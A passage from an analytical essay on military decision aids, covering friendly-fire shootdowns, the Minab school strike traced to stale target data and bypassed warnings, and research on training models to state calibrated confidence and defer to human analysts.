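- If friendly replies get through 99% of the time, silence raises the probability of a missile to 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%.
- If they get through only 80% of the time, silence raises it to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%.

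With the earlier threshold of 93%, a captain should fire in the first situation and check in the second, but the screen looks the same in both. To show its weakest evidence, an aid would have to monitor its own sensors and display "IFF unreliable tonight" beside the label.

Checks were available, and the Navy's investigators called the incident entirely avoidable. They judged the decision to shoot wrong given all the information available to the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they found the decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little training together, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that sailors did not speak up firmly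 enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes that at least one operator had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the ship lost track of it. Another had recognised the jet's radar emissions and reported them by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer relied on unnamed informants and wrote before the Navy published its findings, so these details are less certain. If he is right, the ship already had the correct identification, and getting it to the captain would have mattered more than any setting of the aid's confidence.

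The answer could still have changed after the first launch. The second shot came about a minute later. The strike group's lawyer was the first person on the carrier's side to notice that something was badly wrong, after seeing friendly symbols on what others had called a cruise missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But almost five minutes passed before the group's battle watch captain gave an order to hold fire. The Gettysburg did not fire on a third jet it had targeted.

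Officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected other ships, and that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. After the repairs, crews should be able to infer more from a missing IFF reply, but they would still need to know when the equipment next fails.

### Kuwait and Hormuz in 2026

Most of these questions are still open for the newest cases. Three American F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, two days after the war with Iran began. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

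The explanation changed within days. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on three people familiar with the matter, that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* says the pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones, and notes that the US military had not confirmed this. In June, Iranian state television showed three masked men who said they had flown a raid on an American camp in Kuwait. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reports that they claimed the intrusion caused the confusion, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

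New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treated the incident as a warning about AI and presented a Patriot as the most likely cause. It offered no evidence that AI was involved, and the reports about the fighter suggest that a Patriot was not responsible. If those reports are correct, the key evidence is what the pilot saw on his instruments and heard from his controllers, which nobody has published.

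In the other case, on 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iran had launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and was rescued. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, quote Central Command's preliminary assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". An American official told Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, that American forces had fired on the jet. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, says it is unclear whether anything hit it. A full investigation has begun, but until its findings are released, we cannot say what any machine displayed or how long anyone had to decide.

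The Pentagon also announced that it will say "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The new term covers only attacks on American or allied forces by their own side, so it excludes mistaken strikes on civilians, such as the one on the school in Minab.

### The quick shots that were right

Inquiries are held after something has gone wrong, so an inquiry into a mistaken shot will usually find that waiting would have helped. Other inquiries have found that waiting did harm. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired in its own defence, and the Navy faulted its officers for that. Just over a year later, the captain of the Vincennes fired in nearby waters.

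Investigators also know the outcome when they judge a decision. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because he could have stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias and notes that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board's report is unusual because it also includes successes. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Together with the two fratricides, this record allows a rough estimate of the harm that waiting would have caused.

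On the captain's scale, the two mistaken shots were a loss of 2 × 4 = 8. Suppose crews had instead delayed all 11 shots for a check that always recognised friends, and a fraction *d* of the nine missiles had struck during the delay. The loss would then have been 9 × *d*, so waiting would have been better if *d* was below 8/9, or about 0.89. If shooting down a friend and letting a missile through count equally, the loss from the mistaken shots is only 2, and waiting would have been better only if *d* was below 2/9, or about 0.22.

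None of the three Patriot studies estimates *d*. For a ballistic missile that leaves the crew a few seconds to decide, *d* is probably close to 1, and if so, firing at once was better under either weighting. For the supposed anti-radiation missile, *d* may have been much lower, because the crew had perhaps a minute. One policy for all 11 shots would therefore have been wrong for some of them.

Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 naval analysis that Brookings cites, suggests making it less dangerous to wait. He recommends "tactical patience", in which a machine moves closer for a better look before anyone fires, even though this puts it at more risk. This works for a drone with nobody on board, but the soldiers in a Patriot van or the crew of a cruiser would be taking that risk themselves.

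Marine Corps Times reports that Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times before the Gettysburg's mistake. In many of those attacks the crew presumably fired in time, but the 152-page investigation concerns the night when a crew fired at its own side. The repository in the Senate's bill would likewise collect failures and near misses. To learn how often a fast answer is right, an armed force would also have to record the alarms that proved true, how much time each crew had, and what would have happened if they had stopped to check.

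## The Minab school strike and warnings that were bypassed

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while children were inside. American planners had mistaken the school for part of a naval base. They had much longer to identify it than the crews in the shootdowns, who had at most a few minutes to identify a moving object. CNN later reported that senior commanders had gone ahead despite receiving warnings that their target information was years out of date. Minab is therefore a hard case for the view that stating the uncertainty is enough.

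A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, gives the same two figures from a list of names and found that none of the children was older than 13. The county prosecutor's count of 156, which includes 26 teachers and an unborn child, replaced an earlier Iranian figure of 168.

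Two or three missiles hit the school, depending on the account. They probably landed where they were aimed, but the planners were wrong about what the building was. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and ruled out both a stray missile and spillover from the attack on the Iranian Revolutionary Guard base next door. Amnesty International found that guided weapons also hit 12 structures in that base.

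### How a school stayed on the list

The school was originally part of the base, according to The New York Times (2026). Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, lists other changes visible from above or from the street. The watchtowers were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The school had also had an online presence for years.

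The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to the US military, still classified the building as military. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that entry to create coordinates for the strike without comparing it with current images.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. Senator Kaine (2026) complained to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

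The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence was visible from space. The imagery may therefore have contained evidence that the building was no longer part of the base, and a closer look might have been enough to raise doubt about whether it was.

### What CNN's sources said about the warnings

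CNN reported on 7 July 2026 that, according to three sources, senior officials had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (relayed by Common Dreams). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Two of the three sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", because they didn't want to hold up the target lists at the start of the war. CNN repeated the account later in July. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the decision to bypass the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to the sources.

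This is consistent with the Los Angeles Times's finding that the crucial information never reached commanders, because the two reports describe different messages. The analyst's note said that one building had changed. The alerts were about the age of the records, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they mentioned a school. A commander who read every alert would have learned that the entry might be wrong, but not what the error might be.

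In his letter, Kaine asks why the department ignored the analyst's concerns. As far as anyone has reported, the commanders never saw the analyst's note, but they did apparently ignore the alerts. Fixing the first failure requires a link between the analysts' tools and the target database, while fixing the second requires some way to get a headquarters to heed alerts when it is in a hurry.

### People, Maven or both

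Eighteen days after the strike, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. The sources said the base was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance, and had probably been on a list that Central Command has maintained for decades. They said AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets.

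Bloomberg's investigation in September gave software a larger role. According to EconoTimes's summary, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that, in his own assessment, a person had made the final decision.

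Both accounts can be right about how the error began. People let the record go out of date, and Maven recommended a site based on it. The accounts conflict over what happened next. Albergotti's sources thought that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target, while CNN's sources say that commanders had been given a reason to doubt it. Bloomberg's sources describe staff who trusted the machine, while CNN's describe commanders who knew of a weakness in the data and were in a hurry. These may be different people at different stages, since a junior officer could trust the list while a general overrode the alerts. If they are the same people, automation bias is a poor explanation, because someone who knows the data is stale and proceeds for convenience isn't being misled by a machine.

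Bloomberg's account of Maven's role probably deserves more weight than Semafor's, because it came six months later and from people close to the review. All of these sources are anonymous, though, and some may have had colleagues to protect. Officers who failed to check a target and supporters of the software each have a reason to blame the other side.

Albergotti also argues for more AI. An internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses. An aid that looked for evidence against each entry, instead of accepting the label, might have prevented the strike. This is a fair point about what software could do, but the software Central Command used still failed if it recommended the site from the old label alone.

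### Whether there was time to look

The United States and Israel chose when to begin the war, and the school was a fixed site, so there was time to check it before the strike. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally have looked over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images if anything seemed odd. It is unclear whether anyone requested one. Commanders can also use an optional procedure called target vetting to check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

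Commanders did have a reason to hurry. The first hours of an air campaign are when surprise is worth most, and launchers, aircraft and officers may disperse afterwards. A staff that insisted on checking every old entry before the first missile flew might have delayed all the others. But planners could have left one doubtful building out and still attacked the other 12 structures on time. (Had they known it was a school, they would also have had to ask whether they could safely bomb the base next door while children were in class.)

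Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Its sources said that civilian harm specialists never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that had changed the team's role.

To estimate the work a full check would have taken, suppose that 400 of the roughly 1,000 entries for the first day were old, that ten of those 400 had become schools, clinics or homes, and that checking an entry takes half an hour. These figures are invented. Software would issue a second kind of warning when a public map or business directory shows something civilian at the coordinates, and the figures for that warning are also invented. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hope for such a cross-check.

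| Warning | Entries flagged | Civilian sites among them | Share of warnings that are true | Hours to check all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This record is old" | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 200 |
| "A public map shows a civilian site here" | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 |

A hundred analysts could finish the two hundred hours of checks in two hours each, a modest effort for a force that employs thousands. The checks would also have been worthwhile on the scale used for the barracks. Striking an old entry unchecked has an expected loss of 4 × 0.025, or 0.10, against 0.05 for the delay, and hitting a school full of children is surely worse than the loss of 4 assumed in that example.

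Still, 39 out of 40 age warnings are for military sites. If officers acted on the same share of warnings as are true, as people did in the alarm experiment, they would act on ten of the 400 age warnings and probably catch none of the civilian sites. They would act on eight of the 20 map warnings and catch about three. But the map check misses two civilian sites in this example, and an enemy could list a barracks online as a school. A match should therefore lead an analyst to look at the building, and shouldn't remove it from the list automatically.

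### What each answer would have done

If the decision aid had given its best guess, it would have repeated the site's recorded label, "Revolutionary Guard naval facility." If Bloomberg's reporting is right, Maven supplied something close to this when it recommended the site, although nobody has published what the screen displayed. Just Security warns that such a tool can give an old misclassification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

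Commanders went ahead with the strike even though they had reportedly received alerts that the data was old, so an answer stating the data's age would have told them nothing new. This is the best evidence from a real war that an age warning alone may not stop a strike. But it is only one case, and nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often similar alerts led commanders to drop or re-check other targets that day. Reporters are less likely to learn of those cases because there is no destroyed school to investigate.

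The alerts also lacked most of what a good statement of uncertainty contains. A fuller reply could have read:

> The site is listed as a naval facility, but the newest image is seven years old. A fence and a separate entrance are visible, so it may be a school. The fastest useful check is a current satellite image.

A warning that a target "may be a school" is much harder for a commander to dismiss than "needs re-vetting", which can pass for a formality that applies to half the list. To give the more specific warning, an aid would have needed access to the analyst's tool or the ability to detect the fence in the picture. Because the two databases weren't connected, an aid that had only the target database could at best have produced the alert that commanders bypassed, however carefully it worded its answer.

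An AI decision aid that replied in a chat window that the record was too old to tell would have added little, because the alert already contained the same information. A commander who had set aside the alert could have set aside this reply too.

A block on the strike list could have stopped the entry, but it would have needed two features to save the school. The first is that commanders must release targets one at a time and record a reason for each. If one click could release all 400 old entries, the block would be only another alert. If each reason took a minute to record, releasing all 400 would take a commander six hours and forty minutes, so ordering the checks would be easier.

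Second, only new evidence should lift the block. Staff had already revalidated the school repeatedly, and another review of the same entry would have released it again. The software could require, for example, an image from the past month and a search of the other intelligence tools for notes on the same coordinates. Either would probably have been enough at Minab.

### The legal criticism

The UN mission published its findings in September. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, quotes the mission's judgement that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective. News accounts differ on which crime the mission found. Lotz and AP report indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes reports "making a civilian object the object of an attack", which is more consistent with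 the conclusion that the missiles were meant for the school building. The report isn't legally binding. The White House dismissed it, and the State Department said it gives the findings no credibility.

Just Security reached a narrower conclusion in an analysis written before CNN reported the warnings. It treats the failure to verify as a breach of the law in its own right, because the site was fixed, the United States could observe it freely, and ordinary satellite images showed the change. But the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge for a war crime, and a mistake that began with an old database entry falls well short of that. (The United States has not joined the treaty.) The analysis argues that commanders would be unlikely to be criminally responsible without evidence that someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification.

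If CNN's sources are right, commanders received a warning about old data in general, but not about a misclassified school. That probably falls short of the test for command responsibility. It does more to weaken a defence of good faith, because commanders' belief that the target was lawful is harder to call reasonable if they were told to re-check the evidence.

A bypassed warning also strengthens the charge that Just Security considers most realistic, dereliction of duty under American military law. A prosecutor would have to prove only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. An alert in the target platform, with a record of who bypassed it, could supply much of that proof. The wording of an aid's warnings therefore affects who can later be held to account. A commander who is told "may be a school" would find it much harder to claim ignorance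 than one who is told "old record".

Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the United States to publish its findings and to discipline or prosecute those responsible. It added that armed forces should not base targeting decisions solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations. According to every published account, a person was involved at Minab, so such a rule alone would not have prevented the strike.

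### The unpublished inquiry and the questions in Congress

The Pentagon has the records that could settle most of these disputes. AP (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. According to Cohen, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment indicated within a week that the US was responsible. The third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage.

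A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a first version in April. Central Command then kept it because, according to the official, the failures went back years and needed further study. Only a few officers could read the interviews with those involved, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them. President Trump said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

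Bloomberg reported on 15 October, according to EconoTimes, that senior officials planned to delay publishing the inquiry until after the November midterm elections. It was still unpublished on 23 October and does not appear to have come out since.

Members of Congress have repeatedly pressed the Pentagon to release the findings of its probe into the strike. At a hearing in May, Representative Adam Smith asked Admiral Cooper why the military had not acknowledged the mistake quickly, as it had in earlier cases. Cooper said only that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports a further demand on 13 July. Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date in October.

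In a letter of 24 July, Kaine also asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what procedures exist for reviewing the target afterwards. The second question matters most for the design of a decision aid. An analyst's doubt should be marked on the target's database entry so that every later user sees it and it can trigger a block, but apparently neither happened in 2019.

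Congress also held a hearing on 16 September, the day before news of the UN mission's findings. Witnesses doubted whether human approval is enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Minab supports that doubt, since a person seems to have approved the strike and the approval did not catch the error. It is weaker evidence that the software was too fast for people to keep up, because if CNN's sources are right, the warnings came early enough for a check and commanders decided not to wait for one.

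## How a model could be trained to defer

Training affects whether an aid repeats an old label, like the one at Minab, as fact or points out that it is old. The usual ways of training language models make repeating it as fact more likely.

### Why guessing pays

Developers usually compare models on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing on such tests can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models are asked about 100 buildings, and each model's best guess about any building has a 30% chance of being right. The model that always guesses will score about 30 and the one that always answers "I don't know" will score zero, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring model will pick the one that guesses.

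Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric may still rank that reply below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

Models tend to invent facts even before this stage of training. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, and a model that has never read the date will tend to make one up. The current use of a particular building is the same kind of fact. Training on people's preferences can make this worse, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). The users in Nahar and colleagues' study rated false answers above deferrals, so a model trained on their ratings would have learned to guess.

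The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.8, an error costs 0.8/0.2 = 4 points. Answering at 70% confidence, as with the barracks, earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. At 90% it earns 0.5 and should answer. The captain who counted killing a friend as four times as bad as sparing an attacker arrived at the same 80%.

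Because each question states its own *t*, a single model can learn to work with many thresholds. It should answer the barracks question when *t* is 0.5 and say "I don't know" when *t* is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose this as a change to tests and did not train a model with it. One drawback for a headquarters is that "I don't know" leaves out the model's 70% confidence, which an officer who has to act anyway could use.

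### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept the probability and made it part of the reward. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. The model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between that probability and the 1 or 0, as in the Brier score.

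Suppose the aid answers "military, 70%".

- If the building is military, the reward is 1 − (0.7 − 1)² = 0.91.
- If it is not, the reward is 0 − (0.7 − 0)² = −0.49.

Over many buildings, 70% of which really are military, this averages 0.49. An aid that inflated its confidence to 95% would score slightly more when right (0.9975) but much less when wrong (−0.9025), for an average of about 0.43. In general, an answer that has probability *p* of being right and is given with confidence *q* scores *p*² − (*q* − *p*)² on average. The first term rewards choosing the most likely answer, and the second is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

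Not every penalty for bad confidence works. A common alternative uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Suppose the aid thinks a building has a 50% chance of being military. Under the logarithmic penalty, saying so scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while calling the building a lighthouse with 0% confidence scores exactly zero. The model would learn to give absurd answers with 0% confidence. Under the squared penalty, the honest answer scores 0.25 on average and the lighthouse answer still scores zero.

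Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions they removed one or both of them, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including mathematics and general knowledge. The table shows expected calibration errors, so lower is better.

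| Reward in training | Right, similar questions | Calibration error | Right, unfamiliar sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward removed nearly all the miscalibration on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On unfamiliar questions it halved the calibration error, but confidence was still off by 21 points on average, which is too much for an aid that has to apply a 93% threshold. A model that learned calibration on barracks in one country would need verified examples from another country to be well calibrated there.

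The method also suits short deadlines fairly well. The model normally analysed its own uncertainty in writing before stating a confidence. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, it wrote less than half as much text, and its calibration error on familiar questions rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting is a weak substitute for training. The model trained on correctness alone still had an error of 0.34 when told to analyse its uncertainty.

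### When a person would do better

Even with a calibrated probability, the aid needs a rule for when to hand a question over. The oldest comes from C. K. Chow, who wrote a 1957 paper on machines for recognising characters, which recent work such as *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still cites. In 1970 Chow analysed the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1, a rejection carries a penalty of *c*, and the machine's answer has probability *p* of being right. The expected penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so the machine should answer only if *p* is above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the machine should answer only if *p* is above 80%. The test with a four-point penalty sets the same threshold, because "I don't know" scores one point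 less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores five points less.

Chow's rule needs two thresholds when one kind of error is worse than the other. With the weights used earlier for the barracks, striking without a check is better only above 98.75%, and dropping the target without a check is better only below 5%. The aid should therefore defer between these thresholds, which span almost the whole range.

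The rule also depends on accurate probability estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody has exact probabilities in practice, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites findings that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. An overconfident aid will defer too rarely, even if its owner chooses *c* carefully.

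Chow's fixed cost is the same whoever receives the question. In *learning to defer*, the system also learns how good the person is. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if only accuracy matters, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. Consulting the expert can add a fixed cost, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring as the expert's weighted error plus that fixed amount.

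Suppose the aid has a 30% chance of being wrong about the barracks, and consulting an analyst counts as an extra 5% chance of error. An analyst with this week's image might be wrong 10% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.15 for deferring and 0.30 for answering. An analyst who has only the same old image may also be wrong 30% of the time. Deferring then raises the expected loss to 0.35 without making the judgement more accurate. The officer needs newer evidence more than a second reader, and a system that learns only to send hard cases to people could send this one to an analyst who has no newer evidence.

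Mozannar and Sontag trained one network either to choose a label or to defer to an expert, using examples of the expert's own decisions. In a test with small photographs and a simulated annotator who was right 95.2% of the time, the network labelled about half the images itself and got 99.2% of those right. Together, the network and the annotator reached 96.3% accuracy. Learning to label and to defer at the same time helped most when examples were scarce. In another test with 2,000 training images, the joint method scored 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for a method that estimated the confidence of the model and the expert separately. Armed forces would probably have few suitable examples too, because each one needs the evidence, the analyst's judgement and what a later check found to be true.

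### Slow, overloaded and tired experts

In a headquarters, each deferral also delays the next one. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the queue to Chow's rule. Their system defers when the model's chance of being right is below

1 − (marginal cost of deferral)/(cost of an error)

where the marginal cost includes the delay that one more question causes for later ones. Suppose an error costs 4. With an idle analyst, a deferral might cost 0.4, which puts the threshold at 90%. With a long queue it might cost 1.6, and the threshold drops to 60%. The aid would defer the barracks question at 70% in the morning and answer the same question from the same evidence in the afternoon. Once the queue is full, it can't defer at all.

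This is sensible for customer support, where a doubtful answer may be better than none. It would be a bad rule for planned strikes, because it assumes that the only alternative to asking an expert is to accept the model's answer, when a headquarters can also leave the building off today's list. A queue should therefore delay the strike without changing the standard of evidence. In air defence, where waiting also puts people at risk, the rule of Saketos and colleagues is closer to right.

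Their system also gets feedback only on the cases it defers, because nobody checks the others, and that feedback arrives late. A model that becomes overconfident about old images will stop deferring on them and get no feedback to correct the error. Saketos and colleagues guard against this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough results have come in, which makes the system defer more at first. A headquarters could also have analysts check a random sample of the cases the aid did not defer. The method's mathematics assumes that the experts are always right.

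Real experts get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual load. They trained a system that tracks how many cases a person has handled. One of their simulated experts starts at 80% accuracy, rises to 95% after warming up, then declines towards 50%. The system learns to give hard cases to the person while they are fresh and to handle those cases itself when they are exhausted. It beat earlier methods when each left the same share of the work to the machine, but the tests used only simulated people and ordinary image collections. In the barracks case, a tired analyst is a reason to wait for the next shift, but waiting doesn't make a three-year-old image more reliable.

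### Training on questions about time

Zhou and colleagues, who found GPT-4o poor at noticing when a text could not answer a question about dates, also tried to train the skill. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on worked examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point, and a correct answer earned up to 2, one for an exact match and one for overlapping wording. Any reply could also earn half a point for its format, but wrong answers and needless abstentions earned nothing else.

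The trained model gave exactly the right reply to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for the much larger GPT-4o. But the rewards still favoured guessing. If the model thinks there is a 60% chance that a question has no answer, and is sure what the answer would be otherwise, abstaining earns 0.6 on average and answering earns 0.8. To maximise its reward, the model should abstain only when it is more than two-thirds sure that no answer exists. That is a poor rule when the question is about a building that may be a school.

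The mix of questions mattered even more. In the original training data, 12.4% of the questions had no answer. The trained model abstained on 123 of the 322 such questions in the test, and on 228 that had answers. When the researchers raised the share in training to 50%, it abstained on all 322, but also on 2,544 questions that had answers. It had learned to reply "No Answer" to nearly everything. A model that always abstains scores an average of 0.12 for its answers on the original mix and 0.5 on the balanced one, so the new mix rewarded this shortcut much more.

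The model also abstained less often as the researchers added more extracted facts to the prompt. This is a concern for targeting software, because a long file on a building may contain nothing recent. In another test, giving GPT-4o only the passages relevant to the date in the question raised its score on the easier questions from 40.0% to 45.2%.

### Passing on the reason

Large aids often consist of several models, and one model's deferral can fail to reach the next. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant for shopkeepers at the e-commerce company Shopify, in which a coordinating model sends each request to a smaller specialist. Before training, a request for male customers aged 30 to 50 went to a specialist that had no data on sex or age. It searched the customer labels for those words and found no matches, and the assistant told the shopkeeper that there were no such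 customers. A targeting aid could make the same mistake by reporting "no sign of civilian use" when it lacked access to the tool in which an analyst had recorded the school.

Xie and colleagues trained the specialists to return a category and a short reason when they could not do a task. The four categories are easy to apply in a military setting.

| Category | Example for a targeting aid | What the coordinator can do |
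|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | Two buildings match the description | Ask the officer which one |
| Insufficient input | The newest image is three years old | Request a new image |
| Missing capability | This model can't read radar images | Report the gap |
| Misrouting | The question belongs to the imagery model | Send it there |

People first labelled about 1,200 requests. Four language models then labelled production data, and the researchers accepted a label only when all four agreed. In about 8% of the resulting 13,853 training examples, the correct response was to abstain. Training raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%, while only describing the categories in the prompt raised it to 70.5%. On 2,000 real requests, human experts judged 84% of the new system's sessions successful, compared with 71.5% of the old system's.

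When the trained specialists abstained, they were right 93% of the time, but they abstained on only 70% of the requests where they should have. This is a large improvement for a shop, but on a strike list three in ten bad entries would still get through, so this training can't replace a block on every old entry.

A targeting aid should also have a separate label for policy refusals. At Shopify, the data on sex and age were missing because of privacy rules, so the "missing capability" category included cases that a military user would want labelled as refusals.

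### A training set for the barracks

None of these experiments used military data, but a developer could combine their methods for a targeting aid. The training set would pair one file of evidence about each site with many versions of the question, which would vary in deadline, the rank of the person asking and the tone of the demand. A thousand sites with three deadlines, three ranks and two tones would give 18,000 examples, about as many as Damani and colleagues used. The developer would have to establish each site's true use from a visit or a recent image, because labels from the target database would train the aid to repeat the database.

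| Evidence | Who asks, and the deadline | Confidence that it is military or hostile | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old image of a barracks | Analyst, by tomorrow | 70% | Judgement, age of the image, main alternative, fastest check |
| The same image | General, in two minutes, asking again | 70% | The same |
| The same image and yesterday's patrol report of a school | General, in two minutes | 2% | "Almost certainly a school", with the source |
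| Database entry ten years old, no image | Analyst, by tomorrow | 63% | Deferral that names the image needed |
| Radar track of a probable missile | Ship's captain, in 44 seconds | 95% | "Hostile, 95%" |
| The same track, replayed afterwards | Instructor, no deadline | 95% | Full reply with the evidence |

The percentages are illustrative. In training, the reward would depend on each site's true use, and the aid would have to learn the right confidence from many similar sites.

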